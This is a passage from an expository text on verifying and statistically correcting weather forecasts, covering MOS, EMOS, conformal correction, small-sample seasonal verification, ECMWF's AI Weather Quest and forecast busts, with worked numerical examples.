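Running an AI weather model over past decades takes little compute, but the model has usually been trained on data from those decades. ECMWF trained AIFS ENS version 2 on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022, then on analyses covering 2018 to 2024. A reforecast for 2010 would therefore cover weather that was in the training data. The model's errors could be smaller than they would be on new weather, and so could any bias estimated from them. Backtests of language models on past events have a similar problem.

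Physics-based models have this problem too, though less, because their developers also adjust them to do well on past weather, as ECMWF did when it reduced two sources of uncertainty in Cycle 49r1. But developers adjust far fewer numbers than training does, and the equations limit how closely the model can fit particular days.

AIFS ENS version 2 went live in May 2026, less than 17 months after its training data ended. ECMWF's published scorecards cover January to March 2026, so they include no northern summer, and the period is far too short to estimate how well the model forecasts a once-a-decade storm.

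Developers could hold back more years, but the model would then learn from fewer examples. They could also train several copies, each without a different block of years, and test every copy on the years it missed. This gives a long test record for the training method, but it requires several training runs, and none of the copies is the model that goes into operation. A third option is to test on years before 1979, which ERA5 also covers. Those years have the poorest observations, especially over the southern oceans, so a bad score could come from errors in the starting state or the reference data.

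Leaving a model unchanged for several years would also build up a record on data it wasn't trained on, but Haiden and colleagues found that AI models tend to lose some of their lead over physics-based forecasts unless developers retrain them on newer analyses. Chantry and colleagues expect more data from Cycle 50r1 to improve version 3 of AIFS, so the next round of training will probably include some of the months that could have been used to test it.

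## Correcting forecasts statistically after the model has run

Weather services rarely publish a model's raw probabilities. Some errors recur. For example, a model may always predict temperatures that are too high in a particular valley, or the forecasts in an ensemble may always be too close together. In post-processing, meteorologists measure these errors in past forecasts and remove them from new ones.

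Statistical correction can improve forecasts greatly. When Kocsis and Baran tested wind forecasts at more than 9,000 stations, the raw ensembles from ECMWF's physics-based and AI models both had a worse CRPS than a baseline made from each station's latest 50 observations. After correction, both were significantly better than the baseline up to 11 days ahead.

### Relabelling probabilities

The simplest correction needs only a reliability diagram. In the earlier example of 200 rain forecasts, it rained on 10% of the days with a 20% forecast and on 60% of the days with an 80% forecast. A weather service could publish 10% whenever this forecaster says 20%, and 60% instead of 80%. Over the 200 days, this lowers the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.165 and raises the skill from 16% to 27%. The builder who cancels work when the chance of rain is above 70% would never cancel, and would lose £21,000 instead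 of £31,000.

The gain comes entirely from reliability. Resolution and the ROC area stay the same, because the forecaster still sorts the days into the same two groups. Relabelling could not have helped a forecaster who said 35% every day.

The new score is slightly too good, because the labels come from the same days used to compute it. Labels estimated from n independent past days per group add an average of 0.165/n to the Brier score on new days. With 100 days per group, the increase is about 0.002. With six or fewer, it exceeds the 0.025 gain, and the forecaster's own labels would score better.

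Flowerdew (2014), in *Calibrating ensemble reliability whilst preserving spatial structure*, applies the same idea to whole ensembles. For a set of thresholds, such as different amounts of rain, his method records how often the event occurred when the raw probability fell within each range. Each range needs at least 200 past cases, so the method widens the area around the forecast location until it has enough. It then replaces each raw probability with the observed frequency and builds a new distribution from these frequencies.

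### Model output statistics

Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry of the US National Weather Service developed model output statistics (MOS), the oldest of the methods still in wide use, in the late 1960s. Its first operational product, rain probabilities for the eastern United States, dates to February 1969 (Dallavalle, 2020, *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*). National coverage followed in January 1972. The National Weather Service says that almost every major weather service now uses the technique.

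MOS is a linear regression:

Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

Y is the weather at a station, and the Xs are mostly quantities from the model's forecast. Developers first choose the X that best predicts past observations, then keep adding whichever X most improves the fit until another would help little. For maximum temperature, the early developers settled on ten Xs.

An older method fitted such equations to observations alone and then inserted the model's forecasts as if they were perfect. MOS fits the equations to the forecasts themselves, so the coefficients allow for the model's errors. Suppose the fit for some station is

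observed temperature = 3 + 0.8 × forecast temperature

A linear correction with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 3°C changes a forecast of 25°C to 23°C and one of 5°C to 7°C. The slope usually falls at longer lead times, because the forecasts contain less information and the best estimate moves closer to the climatological average.

For rain, developers code the outcome as 1 or 0, and the equation gives a probability. A linear equation can give values below 0% or above 100%, which is one reason later methods use other formulas.

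### Correcting the whole distribution

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed in 2005, corrects an ensemble's spread as well as its mean. For temperature, the forecast becomes a normal distribution with

mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

A computer searches for the values of a, b, c and d that give the lowest average CRPS over past forecasts. If the ensemble's spread helps to predict the size of its errors, d will be large. If it doesn't, d will be close to zero and c will set a constant uncertainty.

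Suppose an ensemble is 1°C too warm and its spread is too narrow, and the fit gives a = −1, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 2. On a day when the ensemble mean is 24°C and the variance is 1.5, the corrected distribution has a mean of 23°C and a variance of 4. If the raw forecasts are also normally distributed, the chance of exceeding 25°C falls from 21% to 16%, while the chance of exceeding 27°C rises from 0.7% to 2.3%. Correcting only the bias would have lowered the chance of exceeding 27°C below 0.7%.

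Wind speed cannot be negative, so the EMOS version for wind cuts the distribution off at zero. The version for rain needs a distribution with a separate probability of no rain.

Bayesian model averaging, also from 2005, places a small distribution around each member, after correcting the member for bias, and adds them up with weights:

p(y) = w₁ f(y | x₁) + … + w_M f(y | x_M)

Each member's weight reflects how well it has done in the past. ECMWF's members are statistically interchangeable, so they all get the same weight. The method can represent two distinct possibilities. If half the members predict 0°C and half predict 8°C, because a front may or may not arrive, the forecast distribution has two peaks, while EMOS would put its single peak at about 4°C. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013)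 reports that the two methods perform about equally well in practice.

Quantile regression fits each percentile separately, without assuming a distribution. To fit the 90th percentile of temperature, it applies a penalty of 0.9 for each degree the outcome is above the predicted value and 0.1 for each degree it is below. The average penalty is lowest when 10% of outcomes exceed the predicted value. Separate fits can be inconsistent, for example by putting the 80th percentile above the 90th, so developers add constraints or sort the results.

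Neural networks can use many more inputs, such as terrain and forecasts of other quantities, and can learn relationships that nobody has specified. But they need much longer training records. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, add that complex networks sometimes produce unexpected results that are harder to explain.

### Restoring the links between places

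Most of these methods treat each place, quantity and lead time separately, which loses information about which values occur together. Modelling all the relationships between values directly is rarely possible. Schefzik and colleagues calculate that five quantities on a grid of 500 by 500 cells, at ten heights and 72 lead times, make 900 million variables.

Their solution, ensemble copula coupling, borrows the links from the raw ensemble. (A copula is a mathematical description of how quantities depend on one another, apart from their individual distributions.) It takes three steps:

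1. Correct the forecast for each place separately.
2. Draw as many values from each corrected distribution as the raw ensemble has members.
3. Give the lowest value at each place to the member that was lowest there in the raw ensemble, the second lowest to the member that was second lowest, and so on.

Suppose the corrected values are 9, 13 and 17°C for Berlin and 7, 11 and 15°C for Hamburg:

| Member | Raw Berlin | Raw Hamburg | Corrected Berlin | Corrected Hamburg |
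|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14°C | 11°C | 17°C | 11°C |
| B | 10°C | 8°C | 9°C | 7°C |
| C | 12°C | 12°C | 13°C | 15°C |

Member B is still the coldest in both cities. Reordering does not change the set of values at each place, so scores for single places cannot show whether it helped. Flowerdew, who also keeps the members' order, tested reordering on rain averaged over blocks of three by three grid cells. The reordered forecasts did almost as well as forecasts he had corrected directly for the blocks, and much better than a version that ignored the links between places.

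The Schaake shuffle, which Martyn Clark and colleagues described in 2004, takes the order from past observations instead. It picks a set of historical dates and arranges the corrected values in the same order as the weather observed on those dates. This makes the patterns realistic, but they may not suit today's weather. Ensemble copula coupling follows today's forecast but copies any errors in the model about which places vary together.

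### Choosing the past cases

A short training window adapts quickly to the season but gives noisy estimates. If individual forecast errors have a standard deviation of 3°C, a bias estimated from 30 independent days has a standard error of 0.55°C, compared with 0.16°C for 365 days. *COBASE* (2025), which proposes another reordering method, fits EMOS to the previous 30 days. Kocsis and Baran found that 30 days gave unstable results for forecasts more than ten days ahead, so they used 60. Flowerdew used a year because his method also needs data on rare events. Reforecasts can supply 20 years or more of training data.

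Developers also choose which places to combine. A local fit uses only one station's history and can correct that station's peculiarities. A pooled fit has far more data, but Rasp and Lerch (2018) point out in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* that it cannot correct errors specific to one location. If a model is 2°C too warm in a valley and 2°C too cold on the ridge above, a fit that pools the two shows no bias. Kocsis and Baran fitted EMOS locally because it has only four coefficients. Quantile regression has many more, so they sorted the stations into 100 groups, each with similar winds and forecast errors, and fitted one model to each group.

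Neither choice helps with weather that the training cases do not contain. A correction trained on a 60-day window ending in early September has no cases of frost to learn from. Some methods based on decision trees cannot predict a value above the highest one in their training data. EMOS can, but only by assuming that the same formula holds above that value. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) shows that EMOS forecasts can pass the standard reliability checks and still be unreliable for extremes.

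### Correcting AI models

The same methods work on AI forecasts with little or no change. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) ran ECMWF's single AI forecast through the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's existing system without changing its settings. The system uses the previous 30 days of data to correct bias and adjust probabilities. At 569 stations, the AI forecasts improved about as much as the physics-based ones, and in some cases the gain was equivalent to a few days of lead time. Some bias remained, partly because the system corrects towards a gridded analysis that has its own biases relative to the stations.

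Correction can also change a comparison between models. In Kocsis and Baran's test over 79 days in autumn 2025, ECMWF's raw AI ensemble had a CRPS about 4% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble at every lead time. After EMOS, the physics-based ensemble was significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15. From day 5 to day 12, the AI ensemble was slightly but not significantly better. Most of the original gap therefore came from recurring errors, some perhaps due to the AI model's coarser grid, and only a small part came from poorer information about the coming weather. Users who correct forecasts should compare models after correction.

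Relabelling a model's probabilities cannot add information, so services often improve forecasts more by combining models. Suppose one model gives a 20% chance of rain and another gives 60%, for an average of 40%. If it rains, the two models' Brier penalties are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the combined forecast's penalty is 0.36. If it stays dry, the models' average penalty is 0.20 and the combined forecast's is 0.16. Combining them gains 0.04 over their average penalty in both cases, and the gain grows with the square of the difference between their forecasts.

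Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) show in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* that the same arithmetic applies to the CRPS. They combined ECMWF's AI ensemble with the Met Office's detailed UK ensemble, giving 80% of the weight to whichever was better at each lead time. For temperature between November 2024 and January 2025, the blend beat both ensembles at every lead time from one to five days. They chose the weights using scores from the same months, so the results slightly overstate the blend's skill. Combining ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles helped less, probably because the AI model learned from ERA5 and makes errors similar to those of the physics-based model.

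A blend of reliable forecasts may not be reliable itself, because the average of several distributions tends to be too wide. In a separate test, applying ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) to each forecast before blending improved the score, and so did applying it to the blend afterwards.

### Conformal correction

EMOS offers no guarantee that a 90% range will contain the outcome 90% of the time. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, tested a method that does, within limits. It starts with the range between the ensemble's 5th and 95th percentiles and moves both ends outwards by an amount c. Once the outcome is known, it updates c:

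new c = old c + η × (miss − 0.1)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and η sets the size of the steps. With η = 0.5°C, a miss moves each end of the range out by 0.45°C and a success moves it in by 0.05°C. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, and c settles only when about 10% of outcomes fall outside the range.

This works for any sequence of weather. But if temperatures span b degrees and daily forecasts look τ days ahead, it guarantees only that the miss rate after T forecasts is within (b + τη)/(ηT) of 10%. For a 40°C span, five-day forecasts and η = 0.5°C, that margin is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts.

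Convergence was much faster in practice. The team used a version that adjusts percentiles instead of degrees. They applied it to forecasts for 2022 to 2024 from two AI ensembles, GenCast and AIFS ENS, and from NeuralGCM, which combines AI with physics. The raw ranges were mostly too narrow. After correction, coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target in days and within 0.1 points in about a month. EMOS also improved coverage, but by less. The CRPS hardly changed, so the method improved coverage without making the forecasts noticeably more skilful.

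The raw ranges did worse on extreme days, when the outcome was above the 95th percentile for the place and date. Correction helped with extreme temperatures but only marginally with extreme rain. The guarantee does not apply to such days, so a method could miss on all of them and still reach 90% overall.

However, selecting days by their outcome reintroduces the forecaster's dilemma, because even a perfectly reliable forecast can have low coverage on extreme days. For example, a climatological range from the 5th to the 95th percentile contains 90% of all outcomes but none of those above the 95th percentile. The low coverage that Asch and colleagues found across ordinary and extreme days combined is better evidence that the ensembles were unreliable. To test reliability for extremes, a verifier could instead group days by the forecast probability of an extreme.

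### When the model changes

A statistical correction is fitted to the errors of one model version. Glahn warned in 1968 that model output statistics (MOS) would be useful only if the model changed little between the training period and the forecast.

Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll describe in *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes* how the US National Weather Service faced this problem in spring 2001. When they applied the existing MOS equations to a test run of a new version of the service's global model, temperature forecasts for March came out about 2°F colder. This led the modellers to find and fix an error in how the new version handled sunlight reflected by snow, but forecasts for the following weeks were still too cold. *Impact of May 15, 2001 changes to the AVN/MRF model* (2001), a notice from the service's development laboratory (MDL), reported that average errors in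 maximum temperature forecasts had grown by up to 0.5°F. The service launched the new version anyway because it produced fewer false alarms for tropical storms.

Erickson and colleagues then tested which training data worked best after the model changed. Equations fitted to 1992–1999, a period that covered several model versions, did best on the new version, while those fitted only to 1999 and 2000, when the model had been most stable, did worst. The test covered a single month, but it suggests that a varied sample can be more useful than a uniform one when the next version will differ from those in either sample.

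A rolling-window correction adapts by itself, but slowly. If an upgrade makes every forecast 2°C colder, one that uses the average error of the last 30 verified days is still 2°C wrong on the first day and 1°C wrong after 15 days. A correction with fixed coefficients stays 2°C wrong. Ten-day forecasts from the upgraded model can't be verified until ten days after the upgrade, so the rolling correction takes 40 days to adjust fully.

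An unannounced change is worse, because users do not know that the old cases no longer apply. Anyone who recalibrates a language model faces the same risk if its developer can update it without notice. Weather centres reduce the risk by announcing upgrades months ahead and supplying test forecasts and reforecasts from the new version, so that users can refit their corrections before the upgrade goes live.

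## Judging monthly and seasonal forecasts from few cases

Verifiers get 365 outcomes a year at each station from daily temperature forecasts, but only one from a forecast of the average winter temperature. Verification methods that work well for daily forecasts therefore fail, or work only in a cruder form, for monthly and seasonal ones.

Seasonal forecasting is possible because the ocean changes slowly and influences the weather above it. *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* (Weisheimer and Palmer, 2014) explains that El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, is predictable six months or more ahead. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a winter will be colder than normal, but they can't say which days will be cold. Sub-seasonal forecasts, for two to six weeks ahead, are also difficult because the starting state of the atmosphere has lost most of its influence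 by then and slow changes in the ocean help only a little.

### How few cases there are

Reforecasts extend the record into the past, but usually by only 20 to 40 winters. Suppose a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcomes over 20 winters. To find the uncertainty, statisticians first transform the correlation r:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For n independent cases, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 0.42 and the standard error is 0.24, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.05 to 0.90. Converting back gives a correlation between −0.05 and 0.72, so the model could be useless or very good. With 40 winters, the interval for the correlation would still run from 0.10 to 0.63.

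Checking probabilities takes even more cases. If a forecaster's 30% forecasts are reliable, the event's observed frequency over n independent cases will usually lie within 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / n) of 30%. Reducing this margin to 5 percentage points requires

n = 1.96² × 0.21 / 0.05² ≈ 320

If a forecaster gave an event a 30% chance every winter, it would take more than three centuries to check that figure to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. After 30 winters the margin is 16 points, so the forecasts could still be reliable even if the event had happened in 45% of those winters. The same limit applies to an AI system that forecasts elections. According to Haiden and colleagues, ECMWF's seasonal model predicted the change from El Niño to its opposite, La Niña, well in 2024, but one success adds little evidence that a model is reliable.

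Adding more places does not replace the missing years, because a cold winter in Paris is usually a cold winter in Brussels. If n places all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as precise as an average over this many independent places:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the scores at any two places have a correlation of 0.5, 100 places provide about as much information as two independent ones, and so do 1,000. A verifier with 20 winters and 100 places therefore has 2,000 pairs of forecasts and outcomes but only about 40 independent cases. Scores from successive weeks are also correlated. If the correlation between one week's score and the next is a, n weeks provide about as much information as n(1 − a)/(1 + a) independent weeks. When a is 0.3, 13 weeks are equivalent to seven independent ones.

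### Pooling places and using broad categories

Verifiers combine data from many places because a reliability diagram for one place would have only a few cases in each bin. For example, a Met Office diagram combines all grid points in North America over 16 years. When the forecasts gave a 65% chance of temperatures in the warmest fifth, such temperatures occurred about 55% of the time. The bins contain many cases, which makes the curve look precise, but the cases all come from the same 16 years.

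Broad categories also help. Since October 1997 the International Research Institute for Climate and Society has issued probabilities that a season will be below, near or above normal, with each category covering a third of past seasons (Barnston, 2010). Each category occurs about ten times in 30 years, while a one-in-twenty event occurs once or twice. But a slightly warm summer and a record-breaking one can both count as "above normal".

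Scores remain noisy even with three categories. *Seasonal Verification Part 2*, a blog post on NOAA's climate website, reports that US seasonal temperature forecasts since 1995 have had an average skill of about 12% over random guessing, equivalent to being right 41% of the time instead of 33%. But forecasts made only a month apart could go from skilful to worse than random guessing.

Verifiers can estimate the uncertainty of a pooled score with a block bootstrap. If they have 20 winters, they draw 20 at random, allowing repeats, and keep each winter's whole map together. They recalculate the score, repeat the procedure perhaps 1,000 times, and use the range of results as the uncertainty. If they drew individual grid points instead, they would treat neighbours as independent. In the example with 100 places and a correlation of 0.5, this would make the range about seven times too narrow. The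 block bootstrap can't account for kinds of winter missing from the sample, so its ranges also tend to be somewhat too narrow when there are few years.

### Grading reliability in five classes

Weisheimer and Palmer dealt with the small sample by asking a simpler question. They used 30 years of 51-member reforecasts from ECMWF's seasonal model to test forecasts of warm, cold, wet and dry seasons in 21 regions. For each kind of forecast they fitted a straight line to the reliability diagram, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. They estimated the uncertainty of the slope with a bootstrap and sorted the results into five classes:

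| Class | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect | Warm winters in the Sahel |
| 4 | Still very useful for decisions | Wet summers in East Africa |
| 3 | Marginally useful | Dry winters in West Africa |
| 2 | Not useful | Dry summers in southern Europe |
| 1 | Dangerously useless | Dry summers in northern Europe |

Classes 4 and 5 both require the slope's entire uncertainty range to be above 0.5. In class 5 the range also includes 1, the slope of the diagonal, and in class 4 it does not. The limit of 0.5 comes from the Brier score. A group of forecasts with stated probability x and observed frequency o scores better than the climatological frequency c when (x − o)² is smaller than (o − c)², which means o must be more than halfway from c to x. A negative slope is worst, because dry summers then become rarer as their forecast probability rises, and a farmer would do better to ignore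 the forecasts than to act on them.

The classes are easy to understand but less certain than they look. Weisheimer and Palmer used a 75% uncertainty range, about 40% narrower than the usual 95% range. A 75% range misses the true slope a quarter of the time, so even if all 168 combinations of region, season and event were perfectly reliable, about 42 would fall outside class 5. ECMWF warns that the results of a similar assessment, based on 24 years of reforecasts, may not be very robust.

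### Fair scores for small ensembles

Reforecasts usually have fewer members than live forecasts, which lowers their measured skill. Suppose a season is completely unpredictable and an ensemble's members are independent draws from climatology. If the chance of a warm season is one third, a climatological forecast has an expected Brier score of 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. The share of warm members varies by chance, which worsens the expected score of an M-member ensemble to 0.222 × (1 + 1/M). Its skill relative to climatology is therefore −10% with ten members and −2% with 50, even though nothing is wrong with the model. Real seasonal skill is often only a few per cent, so ensemble size can determine whether a model appears skilful.

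In 2014 Christopher Ferro set out "fair" scores that remove this effect. If k of M members predict the event and the outcome y is 1 or 0, the fair Brier score is

(k/M − y)² − k(M − k) / [M²(M − 1)]

The second term equals, on average, the penalty for having few members, so both ensembles above get a skill of 0. The CRPS, which subtracts half the average distance between two members, also has a fair version, which averages only over pairs of different members. Fair scores estimate how well the model would do with an unlimited number of members. This is useful to developers, but someone who receives only ten members should look at the ordinary score.

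Fair scores can cause problems when developers use them to train AI models. If the observed temperature is 20°C and three members predict 20, 20 and 35°C, the members' average distance from the observation is 5°C, and half the average distance between different members is also 5°C. The fair CRPS is the first number minus the second, so it is 0, the same as for a perfect ensemble. Training therefore does not push the third member toward 20°C. ECMWF trains its AI ensemble on an "almost-fair" CRPS (*DJF Awards Webinar*, 2026), which keeps a small part of the ordinary score.

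### Comparing two models on the same seasons

Models tend to fail in the same years, and standard tests for a difference in correlation or squared error don't account for this. If two models' scores each have a sampling variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8, their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. A test that treats the scores as independent assumes a variance of 2, so its standard error is more than twice as large as it should be. Timothy DelSole warned in a talk that such tests may have hidden some real improvements in seasonal models.

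DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, recommend a simpler test. For each case, the verifier moves a line up one step if model A came closer to the outcome and down one step if model B did. If the models are equally good, the line is a random walk and should stay within about 1.96√N of zero after N independent cases. With 20 winters, one model has to win 15 to show a significant difference at the 5% level. With 40, it has to win 27. A model that is better in 80% of winters in the long run would typically reach significance after about 11 winters, but one that is better in 60% would need about 96.

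The test was applied to monthly forecasts of sea temperature in the El Niño region, made two and a half months ahead. CFSv2, an American model, lost to every other model within a few years. New satellite data had changed its starting states in October 1998, so a bias correction fitted to 1982–1998 no longer worked. The test shows when a model starts to lose, which a single average score would not show.

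The test ignores the size of the errors, so a model could win 15 winters by 0.1°C, lose five by 3°C and still pass. Consecutive months also often belong to the same El Niño, so the line can leave the range too easily. DelSole and Tippett tried several ways of correcting for this, but none fully worked. They argue that a winning streak is still useful, because a model that has recently done better will probably continue to do so.

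### Choosing predictors and models on the same years

Even a simple bias correction can make forecasts look more skillful than they are when verifiers test it on the years they used to fit it. If the errors around the bias have a variance of σ², subtracting the average error of n years leaves an expected squared error of σ²(1 − 1/n) in those years but σ²(1 + 1/n) in new ones. With 20 years, the expected squared error is about 10% larger in new years than in the fitted ones, and this difference can be as large as a seasonal model's entire advantage over climatology.

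Searching for predictors is a bigger problem. Suppose a researcher compares 20 winters of European temperature with 50 quantities that have no real connection with it, such as autumn snow cover in different places. If the 50 are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test. The strongest correlation will typically be about 0.54, positive or negative, which looks better than the model with a correlation of 0.4. Choosing among 50 model versions or regions has the same effect.

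Researchers can leave out one winter at a time, fit the forecast to the rest and test it on the missing one. This protects against inflated skill only if they also choose the predictor again each time, without using the missing winter. If they choose the predictor from all 20 winters and refit only its coefficient, most of the false skill remains. Researchers have also studied the same few decades for years and already know which ideas worked in them, so those winters can no longer provide a fully independent test. This makes live forecasts, issued before the outcome is known, especially valuable.

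### The signal-to-noise paradox

Small samples also complicate a long-running puzzle about the North Atlantic Oscillation, the seesaw in air pressure that affects European winters. For many years seasonal models showed no significant skill at predicting it. In 2014 Met Office researchers reported skilful reforecasts over 20 winters, but the predictable part of their ensemble was surprisingly weak (*Signal and noise in regime systems*, 2019). The ensemble mean correlated more strongly with the real winters than with the ensemble's own members.

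*A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) measures this with the ratio of predictable components:

RPC = correlation of ensemble mean with reality / correlation of ensemble mean with a member

If reality behaves like another member, the ratio of the ensemble mean's correlation with reality to its correlation with a single member should be about 1. Suppose the real index and each member have a variance of 1, and the predictable signal accounts for only 4% of a member's variance. The mean of a very large ensemble then has a correlation of √0.04 = 0.2 with a member. If its correlation with reality is 0.6, the ratio is 3. The forecasts are then underconfident, because real winters depart from normal, on average, three times as far as the ensemble mean predicts.

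Strommen, MacRae and Christensen (2023), in *Using reliability diagrams to interpret the 'signal-to-noise paradox' in seasonal forecasts*, show that in a simple linear model the paradox is equivalent to a reliability diagram with a slope above 1. They found slopes mostly above 1 in both ECMWF's and the Met Office's reforecasts. Comparing spread with error is a much poorer way to detect the paradox. In the example, the spread is 0.98 and the typical error is 0.89, so the forecasts look only slightly wrong.

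Forecasters also need many members to find a weak signal. In the example, the mean of ten members would have a correlation of 0.33 with reality, compared with 0.49 for 50 members and 0.57 for 200.

Researchers disagree about the cause:

- Models may respond too weakly. In the real atmosphere, storms can reinforce a shift in the jet stream. A 2022 paper suggested that this feedback is too weak in models, which would shrink the signal without removing it.
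- The atmosphere may switch between a few preferred patterns. *Signal and noise in regime systems* proposes that models reproduce the patterns but do not stay in them long enough. A model could then have a realistic amount of noise and still show the paradox.
- The comparison itself may be faulty. *A hypothesis on ergodicity* argues that with several preferred patterns, averages over an ensemble need not match averages over one real history, as the usual reasoning assumes.
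- The 20 winters may have been lucky.

Strommen and colleagues found different reliability for high and low values of the oscillation, which is some evidence against a simple weak signal and would fit preferred patterns. Luck is harder to judge because a correlation of 0.6 over 20 winters has a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.82, so the example's ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 4. In 2016, Siegert and colleagues concluded that both the high skill and the weak signal were statistically significant. However, people noticed the paradox because the skill was unexpectedly high, and picking out a surprising result tends to exaggerate it. Agreement between centres is also weaker evidence than it seems, since their reforecasts cover many of the same winters. Luck probably accounts for at least some of the gap.

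The answer determines how forecasters should correct the model. If the correlation with reality is really 0.6, tripling the ensemble mean lowers its squared error from 0.80 to 0.64. If the correlation is 0.2, tripling the mean raises the error from 0.96 to 1.12, which is worse than climatology's error of 1.

### The AI Weather Quest

Nobody can tune a live forecast to an outcome that has not happened yet, so ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, which started in August 2025, tests AI methods on live sub-seasonal forecasts. Each week, teams submit global forecasts for days 19–25 and 26–32, giving the probability that temperature, pressure and rainfall will fall in each fifth of the local climatology. ECMWF compares the forecasts with the first release of ERA5 and publishes the scores every week. It also ranks teams over 13-week periods, but only those that submitted every week using the same model, according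 to its *Evaluation System*.

The contest uses the ranked probability skill score, which adds up Brier scores for the thresholds between categories and measures the improvement over climatology. If the true chances of the five categories were 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, a forecaster who gave exactly those chances could expect a score of about 0.08, so small scores can reflect useful information. The score does not correct for ensemble size. If nothing were predictable, an ensemble of ten members would score −0.1, while one of 200, the number ECMWF used for its AI entry (Snell), would score −0.005.

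*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams had taken part in the competition with 74 models by March 2026. Only seven of the 18 teams that qualified for the December–February ranking beat climatology.

A Microsoft-led team won the first two periods at both lead times with MicroDuet, which uses AI to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) describe its main method in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*. One part learns the ECMWF model's past errors for each place and date, and another blends the forecast with recent weather and climatology. In autumn 2025, MicroDuet had a skill of 0.06–0.07 for rain, while the corrected physics-based forecasts from all six weather centres in the comparison did worse than climatology.

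Simple corrections also did well. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center came second for the first forecast week and third for the second in December–February. His rain method took fewer than 100 lines of additional code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer (ECMWF, 2026). His model, LPM, and ECMWF's physics-based model had these skill scores:

| Quantity | LPM, days 19–25 | ECMWF, days 19–25 | LPM, days 26–32 | ECMWF, days 26–32 |
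|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rain | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

Models that used no physics-based forecasts did less well. Over the first two periods, the best of them, from ECMWF's team, significantly beat ECMWF's physics-based model only on rain. MicroDuet significantly beat the physics-based model on every quantity at both lead times.

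A high rank in one period is weak evidence by itself. If 42 teams were equally good and their scores independent, the best would finish about 2.2 standard errors above the average by luck. With the 18 teams that qualified in December–February, the lead would be about 1.8. Many teams start from the same ECMWF forecasts, so their scores are correlated, which reduces this lead. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 42 would lead by about 1.5 standard errors.

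MicroDuet's second win is better evidence, because if the teams were equally good, the winner of the first period would have had only about a 1 in 18 chance of winning again. Its method also improved reforecasts for 2016–2024. Talib and colleagues picked the best model of each type and then tested it on the same weeks, which makes their significance tests less convincing than they look. The leading teams also changed. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* names CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for March–May 2026.

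More models beat climatology as the year went on. In March, Talib and colleagues saw early signs of this and suggested that teams were improving their systems. ECMWF later found, in *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026), that much of the increase came from new models, while the number of skilful established ones stayed fairly stable. Skill was also particularly high during the current El Niño–La Niña event and recent heatwaves, so some of the rise may be due to weather that was easier to forecast.

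ECMWF both runs the contest and competes in it, and Talib, one of the organisers, co-wrote the paper on MicroDuet's method. ECMWF publishes the scoring code and the submitted forecasts so that outsiders can check the results. More than 45 teams had taken part by the end of the first year, according to ECMWF (2026). The second year will add regional rankings, which will be more useful to local weather services but will also make it more likely that a team comes first in some ranking by luck.

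## Investigating the worst forecast failures

Between mid-February and mid-April 2014, ECMWF's six-day forecasts for Europe had an average anomaly correlation of 86%, but the forecast that started on 15 March scored −20%. Assuming one forecast a day, leaving it out would raise the two-month average only to about 88%, so average scores would hardly reveal a failure that users of the forecast would certainly notice. Meteorologists call an unusually bad forecast from a normally good system a forecast bust, and they investigate some busts individually.

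### The definition of a bust

Rodwell, Magnusson and colleagues (2013) defined a forecast "bust" in *Characteristics of Occasional Poor Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for Europe*, and later researchers have used their definition. A six-day forecast of 500 hPa height over Europe is a bust if its anomaly correlation is below 40% and its root mean square error is above 60 m.

The definition of a bust needs both conditions. The average error in early 2014 was 72 m, so a 60 m limit alone would have counted ordinary forecasts as busts. A limit on anomaly correlation alone would count forecasts for calm periods that had the wrong pattern but only small errors.

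*Characteristics of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe* (Rodwell, 2012) had described the team's method a year earlier in ECMWF's newsletter. It reports that ECMWF's busts fell from about 70 a year in 1990 to about five in 2011, counting one forecast a day. Five a year is too few to study statistically, and older busts came from older model versions. The team therefore used forecasts from the fixed model version behind ERA-Interim, the reanalysis that preceded ERA5, which included 584 busts between January 1989 and June 2010.

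### A common precursor over North America

The team averaged the weather maps for all 584 busts, a method called compositing. Averaging removes features that differ from case to case and keeps those that many cases share. If the maps have a standard deviation of 100 m at some point, the average of 584 independent maps has a standard error of about 4 m.

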